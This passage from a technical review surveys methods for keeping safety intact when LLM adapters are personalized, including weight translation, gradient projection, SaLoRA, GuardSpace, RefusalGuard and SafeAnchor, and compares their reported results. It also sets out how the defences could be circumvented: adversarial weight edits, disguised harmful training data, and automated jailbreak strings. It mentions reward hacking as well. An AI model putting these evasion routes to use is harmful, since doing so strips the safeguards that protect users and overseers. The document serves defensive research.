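A single safety adapter applies the same correction to everyone. Arazzi and colleagues argue that adapters trained on different subjects need different corrections, and their method, neural weight translation, computes one for each adapter. They trained adapters in pairs, using the same professional data for both but adding safety examples for only one. They then trained a network to convert the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of the safe one. To repair a new adapter, the provider passes its weight matrices through the network and loads the result in place of the original.

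The method combines two such networks. One makes small corrections and preserves most of what the adapter learned, while the other makes large corrections and is much more destructive. For each matrix, a small router looks at summary statistics of the weights and chooses a number g between 0 and 1:

W_repaired = (1 − g) W_small + g W_large

The destructive network could undo personalization. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on professional questions by an average of 23 points and made adapters for different subjects almost identical. It also replaced their professional tone with that of a generic assistant, even on harmless questions, which would defeat the purpose of Marta's adapter. The combined method lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

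Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the combined method cut average attack success from about 70% to 13%, and the repaired adapters' answers stayed about 88% similar to the originals. It worked less well on 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public site. The share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two of the adapters became more harmful. Two automated jailbreak attacks still succeeded about 28% and 33% of the time, according to a guard model.

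These experiments started from pretrained models, so a provider would have to train a new translator on adapter pairs for its own base model. Making those pairs requires both personal data and safety examples. A provider that has both could instead train the adapter on a mix of them, which left attack success at 2.00% in the same study, compared with 10.46% for translation. Translation makes more sense for old adapters whose training data is gone.

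### What the repair costs per user

Safe LoRA requires very little computation per user. The matrix C depends only on the base model, so the provider can build it once and use it for everyone. Hsu and colleagues measured a build time of 0.0086 seconds per matrix with the faster formula and 2.17 seconds with the exact one. Because C(ABᵀ) = (CA)Bᵀ, the repair changes only A, and the adapter stays the same size. For a rank-8 adapter with 64 updates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplying every A by its C takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, roughly as many as generating a single token. CSULoRA requires more computation per adapter, but its projections also depend only on the base model.

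A shared safety adapter needs no computation for each new user, although it adds a little computation to every response. Two rank-8 adapters placed side by side act as one rank-16 adapter. Compliance2LoRA has to generate an adapter for each combination of policies, but many users can share each adapter.

Neural weight translation takes far longer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the combined method took 565 seconds per adapter, more than half the 1,033 seconds needed to train an adapter with an added safety penalty. Repairing a million adapters would take about 157,000 hours on the same machine, and the provider would have to repeat the work whenever the adapters changed. These figures exclude the time needed to check whether a repaired adapter still refuses harmful requests and still writes like its user.

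### Who can undo the repair

A repair helps only while the provider serves the repaired weights. Training Marta's adapter on new data next month can bring the damage back, so the provider has to repair the adapter after every update. It must also make sure no older, unrepaired copy goes back into use.

Users can't skip the repair, but they can choose training data to get around it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it. For an open model such as Llama 2, anyone can compute the alignment matrix, train adapters at home, apply the repair to them, and keep changing the data until some harmful behaviour survives. They can aim for the threshold by choosing data that also moves the update along V, which would raise its similarity. Safe LoRA leaves a layer unchanged even if it is only just above the threshold. CSULoRA has no threshold,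 but a larger overlapping part still lowers its penalties on the other blocks. A provider with a closed model can keep its alignment matrix secret, which makes this kind of testing much harder.

Arazzi and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who has the translator and can edit an adapter's weights before submitting it for repair. They adjusted one adapter so that the translator's output would match the original unsafe weights. After repair, the model answered 85.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the attack. The attack left a trace because it had to move the weights almost directly against the correction, but they did not build a detector for it. Someone who only supplies training data to a hosted service would find this attack much harder, since they can't set the weights directly.

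Weight holders don't need any of these tricks, because they can leave out the repair or train the repaired weights again on harmful examples.

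## Keeping training updates out of safety-relevant directions

A provider that runs the training can try to keep harm and style from mixing in the first place, rather than separating them afterward with a repair. To do this, it finds the parts of the model that produce refusals and limits how far the user's data can change them. Most of these methods need a few hundred harmful requests to find those parts, but don't require adding refusals to the user's data.

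The methods share one form:

minimize L_user(Δ) while keeping ‖E(Δ)‖ small

Here Δ is everything that training changes, L_user is the loss on the user's examples, and E(Δ) is the effect of Δ on the weights or activations that the provider wants to protect. A method can remove that effect entirely with a projection, or it can add a penalty such as λ‖E(Δ)‖² to the loss, which still allows some effect if it reduces L_user enough.

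### Projecting a gradient

Suppose an adapter has only two weights, and refusals depend on movement in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Marta's emails produce the gradient g = (2, 1). The overlap between the two is g·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of g that lies along v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it gives

g − (g·v)v = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

This remainder is at right angles to v, so a training step along it leaves the model's position along v unchanged. With several protected directions, the provider makes them the columns of a matrix V and uses g − VVᵀg.

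Projection slows learning. A small ordinary step of size η lowers Marta's loss by about η‖g‖² = 5η, while the projected step lowers it by only about η. The slowdown is this large because most of her gradient lies along v. A real layer has thousands of directions, so protecting a few of them slows learning only slightly unless much of the gradient from the user's data lies along them.

### Restricting what the adapter can change

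In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-chat-7B to recognize harmful prompts paired with refusals. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer, and they concluded that training had altered the features refusals depend on. But the information may only have moved to directions the old classifier didn't use, which would fit the evidence from Guo, Chen and colleagues that a damaged model still recognizes harmful requests.

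SaLoRA protects the outputs of each layer. The provider runs about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals through the base model, collects a layer's outputs, and finds their 32 strongest directions. With these as the columns of U, the safety module is the fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ

and the layer computes W′x + CABᵀx. Whatever training does to A and B, C removes any output in the 32 protected directions. In a layer of width 4,096, the adapter can still change the output in the other 4,064, including on harmful requests, and later layers may respond to those changes.

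The safety module also makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore start the adapter from a part of W active on the user's data, and subtract the same part from the frozen weights so the model's behaviour doesn't change at the start. The provider has to store those starting values too, which doubles the size of each user's adapter.

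Their main comparison used one pass through Alpaca with rank-16 adapters. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, judged the responses to harmful requests:

| Model | Attack success before training | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
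| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

To measure task performance, Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 model on commonsense questions. SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy across eight tests, compared with 59.2% for plain LoRA. More than half of that gain came from one test, HellaSwag. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with SaLoRA and 7.8% with plain LoRA.

Li and colleagues used harmful requests from AdvBench both to build the safety module and to test it. They kept the two sets separate, but the results still provide little evidence about other kinds of requests. All the training data in these comparisons was harmless.

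Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later had trouble reproducing SaLoRA. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, they report that it did worse than every other method they compared when 10% of the training data was harmful. They left SaLoRA out of their tables, so we don't know how much worse it did, and their version of the code could be at fault.

### Staying along the alignment direction

*AsFT* (2025) needs no harmful requests. It uses the alignment matrix, as Safe LoRA does, but applies it during training. The loss penalizes only the part of the adapter's update that is at right angles to the alignment matrix. The idea is that a model can move some way along the matrix's direction and stay safe, but soon becomes unsafe if it moves at right angles to it.

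This is close to the reverse of the projection above. If v were the alignment direction, AsFT would leave (1.2, 1.6) alone and penalize (0.8, −0.6). The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other, because the direction in which safety training moved the weights may not be the one to which refusals are most sensitive. But the penalty wouldn't discourage subtracting the whole alignment matrix, since that movement lies exactly along the alignment direction. Subtracting it would turn the base model back into the pretrained model, which never learned to refuse.

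### Cancelling the adapter on harmful inputs

Zhang and colleagues' own method, GuardSpace, works on a layer's inputs. The provider feeds harmful requests through the base model and puts the inputs that reach a given layer into the columns of a matrix X. It then computes S = XXᵀ and takes the directions in which S is zero, meaning those that the harmful inputs never use. These directions form the null space. With them as the columns of Q, the layer computes

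W′x + ABᵀPx, where P = QQᵀ

For any input x from the harmful set, Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing, however much A and B have changed.

If every harmful input were a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), P would turn all of them into (0, 0). An ordinary input of (1, 0) would become (0.64, −0.48), which the adapter could still use to learn Marta's style. When every adapted layer has an exact P, the first layer's output on a listed request stays the same, so the next layer receives the same input, and this continues through the last layer. The adapted model is then exactly as likely as the base model to begin its response with a refusal.

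GuardSpace also chooses which of the existing weights to train. It splits the product WS into components and ranks them by how much they contribute on harmful inputs. It then multiplies the 128 weakest components by the inverse of S, to undo the multiplication by S, and uses the result as the adapter's starting values. The rest stay frozen.

The guarantee is probably only approximate. Zhang and colleagues built P from 520 prompts. If the prompts average at least eight tokens, they supply over 4,096 input vectors, which would normally span all 4,096 directions in a layer of that width. No direction would then have exactly zero strength, so P would be zero and the adapter could learn nothing. The adapters did learn, so the code presumably treats very weak directions as zero. Harmful requests also contain many ordinary words, so some of the directions that P blocks must matter for harmless text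 too.

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and measured how many responses to new harmful requests a classifier flagged as unsafe. Each cell gives attack success first and task accuracy second:

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.4% / 28.9% | 2.4% / 64.7% | 2.4% / 13.8% |
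| Plain LoRA | 48.0% / 94.5% | 17.6% / 84.3% | 56.0% / 23.8% |
| Mixed safety examples | 9.2% / 93.4% | 16.8% / 84.3% | 17.6% / 19.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2% / 89.2% | 5.6% / 81.2% | 36.0% / 23.6% |
| AsFT | 6.0% / 93.3% | 4.0% / 84.3% | 14.4% / 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 1.2% / 95.6% | 2.4% / 85.6% | 3.6% / 28.0% |

GuardSpace kept attack success at or near the original level and had the best accuracy on two of the three tasks. The comparison was somewhat unfair to mixing, which used only about ten safety examples, 10% of the number of harmful ones. Even so, on Gemma-2-9B-IT and the maths data, mixing matched GuardSpace's 2.8% attack success and had better accuracy (76.2% against 70.2%).

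The maths runs without harmful examples are closer to Marta's case. Attack success was only 8.8% with plain LoRA, so there was little damage to prevent, and AsFT (2.4%) and GuardSpace (2.8%) were about equally safe. The difference between them grew as the share of harmful examples rose. At 20%, attack success was 20.8% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

The projection accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Removing it raised attack success on the maths data with 10% harmful examples from 3.6% to 52.0%, whereas restoring LoRA's usual starting values raised it only to 5.2%. Attack success also depended on the number of harmful prompts used to build P. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

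### Penalizing changes to refusal activations

RefusalGuard leaves the weights alone and trains small edits to the activations, which replace an activation h with h + Δ(h). Before training, the provider uses the base model to find a few directions in the activations that are linked to refusing. If K has these as its columns, then P_ref = KKᵀ picks out the part of any change that falls inside this refusal subspace, and training minimizes

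L = L_user + λ · average of ‖P_ref Δ(h)‖²

Edits outside the subspace cost nothing.

The penalty is averaged over the user's training data, so it has the same weakness as a KL penalty computed only on Marta's emails. Each edit is a combination of a few trained directions. If the penalty turns those directions away from the refusal subspace, the protection applies to every input, including harmful requests. But training can also lower the penalty by keeping the edits small only on her emails, in which case the penalty doesn't limit them on a request for help with fraud. The remedy, as with the KL penalty, is to include harmful requests in the average.

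In its main comparison, *RefusalGuard* tests models after training on just ten harmful examples. On AdvBench, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 70.5% with plain LoRA and 0.85% with the paper's method. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 69.0% and 1.25%. The Llama model's maths accuracy was lower with the method, at 67.0% compared with 76.0% for plain LoRA.

These safety figures are hard to accept as they stand. In the same table, 21% of the protected Llama model's responses on AdvBench received a top or near-top harmfulness rating, but fewer than 1% counted as successful attacks. On a second set of harmful requests, the figures were 33% and 2%. The paper doesn't explain how a model that refuses almost every harmful request could produce so many responses rated this harmful.

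The tests on harmless data have the same problem. Between 24% and 26% of the protected Llama model's responses on AdvBench received a top or near-top harmfulness rating, although attack success was below 5%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and AdvBench, the results were:

| Training data | Attack success, plain LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, plain LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
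|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Plain LoRA does far more damage here than in the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found that training the same model on the same maths dataset left it about as harmful as before. The greater damage to the baseline makes any defence look more impressive by comparison.

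The provider sets the trade-off between safety and task performance through λ. In a separate test, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut attack success from 41% to 12% and lowered the task score from 0.781 to 0.772. At 0.5, attack success was 7%, the same as before training, and the task score was 0.749.

### When one model goes through many updates

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how safety loss adds up over repeated updates by training one model on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples for each subject.

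SafeAnchor protects directions in the adapter's own weights. It takes 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and measures how sensitive the model's predictions on them are to weight changes in each direction. This gives a matrix F for each layer, the same kind of matrix that linked weight changes to KL divergence earlier. Only about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, and these become the columns of V.

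At every training step, SafeAnchor projects the user's gradient away from V, but in layers where safety seems less concentrated it puts a fraction α of the removed part back:

g_new = (g − VVᵀg) + α VVᵀg

In the two-weight example with α = 0.25, the gradient becomes (0.8, −0.6) + 0.25 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.1, −0.2). Training then moves the weights slightly in the protected direction, and the model learns faster. A KL penalty on the 500 examples also discourages the model from drifting from its previous version.

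After each subject, the provider tests the model on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% from its original level, the provider briefly trains the model on safety examples. This happened after 3 of 15 updates. The provider then measures the sensitive directions again in the updated model and merges them with the old ones. Skipping the merge lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1.

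That score is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias, each out of 100. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell as follows:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples in each round | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

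After the first three subjects, SafeAnchor's average task score was 61.4, close to plain LoRA's 62.7. On a Mistral model, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with plain LoRA. Their task scores were 63.8 and 65.3, respectively.

Because the safety score is an average of three parts, it can't be converted into an attack success rate. A score of 85.2 could come from a refusal rate as low as 56% if the other two parts were perfect. The table is still the best evidence that mixing in safety examples can fail slowly. The score falls by about eight points per round, a drop that someone testing only after the first round might excuse.

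SafeAnchor doesn't stop the erosion either. Its model lost about two points per round, and at that rate Marta's model would lose about 24 points over twelve monthly updates. A month of her emails contains far fewer than 5,000 examples, so her model might lose less. But her updates would also all push in similar directions, while the experiment moved to a new subject each round. The method also takes a lot of computation to run on a separate adapter for each user. Finding the sensitive directions took 12.4 minutes per round on two A100 processors, and each training step took about 18% longer.

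A fixed projection on the inputs might suit repeated updates better. If two updates both use GuardSpace's P from the original base model, their combined effect on a listed harmful input is A₁B₁ᵀPx + A₂B₂ᵀPx = 0, and the same holds for any number of updates. When P is only approximate, each update can have a small effect on these inputs, and those effects could add up. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so they don't show how fast this would happen.

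### Users who know the defence

None of these experiments involved a user who knew about the defence and chose training data to get around it. The harmful examples in the GuardSpace and RefusalGuard tests were ordinary harmful requests with harmful answers.

Two of the teams tested their methods against prompt attacks, using text strings that an automated search had found to make models comply. Li and colleagues built the strings on other models and found that SaLoRA kept Llama 3.1 about as safe as the original. Guo and colleagues report that their model refused 78.4% of such attacks after training on three subjects, compared with 31.2% for plain LoRA, but they used a shortened search with 20 steps instead of the usual 500. In both tests, the attacker could not influence the training.

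A user determined to get around GuardSpace would look for harmful examples whose activations lie mostly outside the directions that P blocks. Requests disguised as maths problems or insurance letters might work, since P comes from openly harmful requests. If the base model is open and P came from a public set such as AdvBench, the user could test candidates at home, as with Safe LoRA. SaLoRA and SafeAnchor also derive their protected directions from example requests, so they would be vulnerable to a similar search. A provider can make this harder by writing its own harmful requests, including disguised ones, and keeping them secret. But Marta's adapter can no longer freely use any direction the provider adds to the protected set.

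## Whether safety has separate directions in the weights

Protecting directions in the weights interferes little with personalization only if refusals depend on a few directions that Marta's writing style doesn't need. Safe LoRA, AsFT, SaLoRA and SafeAnchor all rely on some version of this assumption, though they look for the directions in different places. The assumption holds only if harmful training moves the weights mostly along the safety directions and harmless training moves them mostly along others. If both kinds of training use the same directions, a provider can protect refusals only by blocking much of what the user wants.

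### Keeping only the candidate directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They took candidate safety directions from the alignment matrix, as Safe LoRA does, and from the weight changes produced by training a pretrained model only on safe responses. The projection onto the k strongest directions is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are those directions.

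They trained each model's full weights, not an adapter, on 20,000 maths problems and separately on 4,000 harmful examples. They then replaced each update ΔW with PΔW, which keeps only the part along the candidate directions. After maths training, they measured accuracy on school maths. After harmful training, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses to AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

Any projection removes part of an update, so a fall in harmfulness doesn't show that the chosen directions have anything to do with safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore added two controls. One picks k directions at random from the same matrix instead of the strongest k, and the other takes k directions from a matrix of random numbers.

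The share of an update's squared size that survived, ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖², grew in step with the number of directions kept. It was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and for real and random directions, so harmful updates were not concentrated in the candidate directions. The effects on behaviour did differ. These are the results for directions from the alignment matrix and for the random-matrix control, with maths accuracy first and harmfulness second:

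| Model | Before training | Whole update | Strongest half of alignment directions | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 61% / 2.09 | 55% / 1.92 | 53% / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 72% / 2.16 | 65% / 1.81 | 64% / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 2.12 | 76% / 1.66 | 75% / 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 36% / 4.07 | 25% / 3.51 | 22% / 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.41 | 26% / 2.61 | 25% / 2.15 |

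On every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both the maths gain and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any training has a large effect.

However, the two effects weren't quite equal. Averaged over the five models, the alignment half kept 47% of the maths gain and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for the random half. The maths gains are small and rounded, so the exact gap is unreliable. But Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment matrix, and here that part raised harmfulness more than a random part of the same size.

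### Removing them from a mixed update

A provider is more likely to face an update that mixes useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the candidate directions using (I − P)ΔW. They report that usefulness and harmfulness fell together as they removed more. Removing the alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, without lowering harmfulness any faster.

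The printed tables don't match this description. Their captions refer to keeping the directions, and both scores rise as the share of directions grows. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the strongest half of the alignment directions gives 65% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69, and the random half gives 64% and 1.57. Six of the control scores for Llama-2-7B are identical to those from purely harmful training, even though the whole updates scored differently, at 3.08 and 3.41. This looks like a copying error, so the removal test deserves less weight than the first test.

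On the two smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point under every projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. The changes in harmfulness therefore didn't come from breaking the models or making them refuse everything.

### Measuring overlap between updates

These tests cover only the directions that the researchers chose in advance. To look for safety directions elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with one another. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the strongest directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, their subspace overlap is

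‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space. For random directions in a layer of width d, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse and harmful training undoes this, so if refusals had their own directions, both updates should change the weights along them. But the safety and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more. In the models trained only on safe responses, the useful and safety updates were the most similar pair.

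This is good evidence that no large region of the weights is devoted to safety, but the measure could easily miss a small one. Suppose two updates each have 100 strong directions in a layer of width 4,096 and share only one, which refusals depend on. Chance alone gives an overlap of about 0.024, and the shared direction adds only about 0.01. The useful and harmful updates may also have looked alike because they started from the same model and used the same training settings.

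Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. The activations from the two harmful collections were not consistently closer to each other than to those from the maths problems. This comparison has a similar limitation, because two sets of activations can share most of their strong directions and still differ clearly along one.

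In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations. Across six models, even after harmful fine-tuning, the classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But this separation may have little to do with safety training. The figure was 91% to 94% in pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, and about 84% for a classifier given only the words in the prompts.

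### The case for separate directions

Both teams cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single refusal direction in a model's activations. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this result but argue that it shows only how sensitive one model is to that direction. The direction might also serve other purposes, or stop controlling refusals after fine-tuning.

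Lee and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. After harmful training of Llama-3.1-8B, copying in the undamaged model's whole internal state at one layer restored refusals, but adding back the refusal direction recovered little.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, the October 2025 study behind the separate safety adapter, claims that refusal training with LoRA changes the model in a subspace nearly at right angles to its existing abilities. The study compared the eight strongest input directions of the refusal update with those of the model's original weights, and recorded the largest cosine similarity between any pair. The similarity was usually below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 when all the weights were trained. It was also lower for a safety adapter than for finance and code adapters, and the safety adapter did less damage to general performance.

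A score below 0.1 is weak evidence of separate directions, because two random sets of eight directions in a layer of width 4,096 would typically score about 0.04. The original weights also use far more than eight directions, so an update can avoid the strongest eight and still interfere with the rest. The most useful finding is that the LoRA updates did less damage than training all the weights, even though they were larger in most layers. Small updates therefore can't explain why the safety adapter preserved the model's abilities.

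The strongest evidence for separate directions comes from gradients. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that safety gradients in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were concentrated in fewer directions than maths or code gradients. The ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of gradients from safety examples, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code.

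Their method recomputes the safety gradient at every training step, using a single example of a refusal. If the user's gradient points against it, so that the next step would make the refusal less likely, the method removes the part of the user's gradient that lies in about ten safety directions. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. On the Llama model, the results were:

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, projected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, projected |
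|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Database queries | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |

Ten random directions out of 4,096 would contain about 0.24% of a gradient's squared size on average, so removing them should change almost nothing. The ten safety directions therefore seem to matter. It is still unclear why a Mistral model answered 23.6% of harmful requests before maths training but 1.8% after maths training with the projection. Protecting existing refusals wouldn't make a model that much safer, so the method must have done something else as well.

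### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because papers use "safety directions" to mean different things. Ponkshe and colleagues derive theirs from the alignment matrix, the difference between the weights of two finished models, which reflects everything the later model learned. Zhang, Ma and colleagues use the gradient to find which weight changes would affect a refusal at the current point in training, and they repeat this as training proceeds. The gradient could be a good guide to refusals even if the alignment matrix is a poor one. The October 2025 study compares refusal training with the model's original weights, so it gives little evidence about whether refusal training overlaps with what a user's data would teach.

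A direction that matters for refusals can also matter for other things. In the earlier two-weight example, most of Marta's gradient lay along v, the direction that mattered for refusals. Harmful training also may not need any particular direction. *Safety Anchor* (2026), a different method from SafeAnchor, restricted harmful training to eight randomly chosen subspaces in turn. The training succeeded in all eight, with updates nearly at right angles to one another.

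Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they froze whole layers. They found the depth at which copying the undamaged model's state into the damaged model restored refusals, froze every layer up to that point, and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusals still fell almost to zero on all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The same freeze preserved refusals with only five harmful examples, so knowing which layers refusals depend on may help more against accidents than against determined users.

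Ponkshe and colleagues make the broader claim that projection can't reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. This conflicts with the maths and database results above. Their experiments are convincing for the strongest directions of the alignment matrix, but they didn't test directions that the provider recomputes from refusals during training, and they measured usefulness only on maths.

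### Whether projection mostly shrinks the update

Projection might also reduce harm just by making the update smaller. For a small update ΔW, any score changes by roughly ⟨G, ΔW⟩, where G is the score's gradient and the brackets denote the sum of entry-by-entry products. If P keeps a random share ρ of the directions, the change becomes ⟨G, PΔW⟩, which averages ρ⟨G, ΔW⟩. Keeping a random half of the directions should therefore have about the same effect as halving the update, on both refusals and writing style.

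Halving an update can look like a good defence if harmfulness falls faster than task performance. On Llama-2-7B, keeping a random half of the update's directions preserved half of the maths gain but only a quarter of the rise in harmfulness. A researcher who got those results from a "safety projection", without testing a random control, might well conclude that the projection had found the harmful part of the update.

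This explanation could apply to several successful methods. Safe LoRA's faster formula both shrinks and redirects updates, and CSULoRA shrinks them by design. The main test of GuardSpace's projection compares it with using no projection. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that on Qwen-2, most Safe LoRA projections were identical whether the provider built the matrix from the pretrained model or from a version trained on 500 safety examples. The exact choice of directions may not matter much, although both matrices could have captured the same safety directions.

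Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with simply shrinking the update to the size of the projected one. Projection restored refusals better after ordinary attacks, but shrinking did equally well against two attacks designed with the defence in mind.

Even the advantage against ordinary attacks is hard to interpret, because a random projection would also tend to remove more harm than shrinking the update to the same length. Keeping a random half of the directions leaves about 71% of the update's length but, on average, only half of its effect, while shrinking the update to 71% of its length leaves 71% of its effect. The random projection would also remove more of the useful learning.

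### An experiment that would decide

A fair comparison would match the methods on how much useful learning survives. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise argue for judging safety measurements against capability. A provider could train adapters for several hundred users, add harmful examples to some of the histories, and make three sets of corrected copies of each adapter:

- projections onto the proposed safe directions, at several strengths
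- the original update multiplied by numbers between 0 and 1
- projections onto equally many random directions, with repeated random draws

The provider would then plot attack success against task score for each set. If projection gives lower attack success than the other two at the same task score, the chosen directions contain information about safety. If the three curves coincide, multiplying the adapter by 0.7 would work just as well as projection.

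Ponkshe and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of harmfulness at equal maths accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The alignment half reached 26% maths accuracy with a harmfulness score of 2.61. Interpolating between the random projections gives a score of about 2.3 at the same accuracy, so keeping the alignment directions did worse than keeping random ones. However, the accuracy and harmfulness scores come from separate training runs, and a proper test would measure both on the same adapter.

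Methods that project during training need a slightly different control. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which studies models that learn from their own judgements, offers a design. The paper records the length of every step in the defended run, then repeats ordinary training with each step rescaled to match. It rescales the final weight change instead of the gradient because the optimizer can largely undo a change in gradient size. The provider would still have to vary the step lengths until the two runs reached the same task score.

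The answer could depend on which task score is used. Lee and colleagues repaired adapters trained on mixed data by removing the strongest directions of each update, stopping as soon as refusals returned. On average, the repaired adapters kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference text, but only 28% of their improvement in producing text that overlapped with it. The second measure is closer to what Marta would notice, because it depends on the text the adapted model generates.

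## Using one shared harm model to constrain personal rewards

A provider can also give each user a personal reward model and combine it with one harm model, shared by everyone, that scores how harmful a response is. This method judges the responses themselves, so it doesn't depend on refusals having their own directions in the weights. Marta's ratings change how her assistant writes but not how the harm model scores responses. How well this works depends on how the provider combines the two scores and how often the harm model is wrong.

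### Learning a reward from a few comparisons

A personal reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same request, where the user has picked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in reward into the probability that user u picks y₁ over y₂:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_u(x, y₂) − r_u(x, y₁)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the user chooses either one is 50%. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 8 has a 99.97% chance. Training adjusts r_u to make the user's actual choices as probable as possible.

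One person makes few such choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, worked with 1,287 people who had rated responses in about six conversations each. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, trains two base reward functions, φ₁ and φ₂, on many users, and gives each person only two weights:

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

Each user's weights start from shared values chosen to adapt quickly and are then updated with one training step on that user's comparisons. The personalized models correctly predicted 64.9% of held-out test choices, compared with 64.4% for a single model for everyone built on the same features. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was 37.9%, worse than random guessing, though some of that is probably due to chance because each person had so few conversations.

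With only two weights, Marta's dislike of caveats easily carries over to refusals. Suppose φ₁ measures directness and φ₂ measures politeness (the real functions have no such labels), and Marta's weights are 4 and 1. An answer that helps her claim for the invented water damage scores 2 on both, so its reward is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. A refusal scores 0 for directness and 2 for politeness, so its reward is 2. The gap of 8 comes entirely from her choices between harmless answers.

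Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't enforce safety constraints. They also warn that learning from so little feedback may worsen reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward.

### Penalty, average limit or threshold

Let h(x, y) be the harm model's score, with 1 for the fraudulent claim and 0 for the refusal. The simplest combination subtracts a weighted penalty:

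r_u(x, y) − ν h(x, y)

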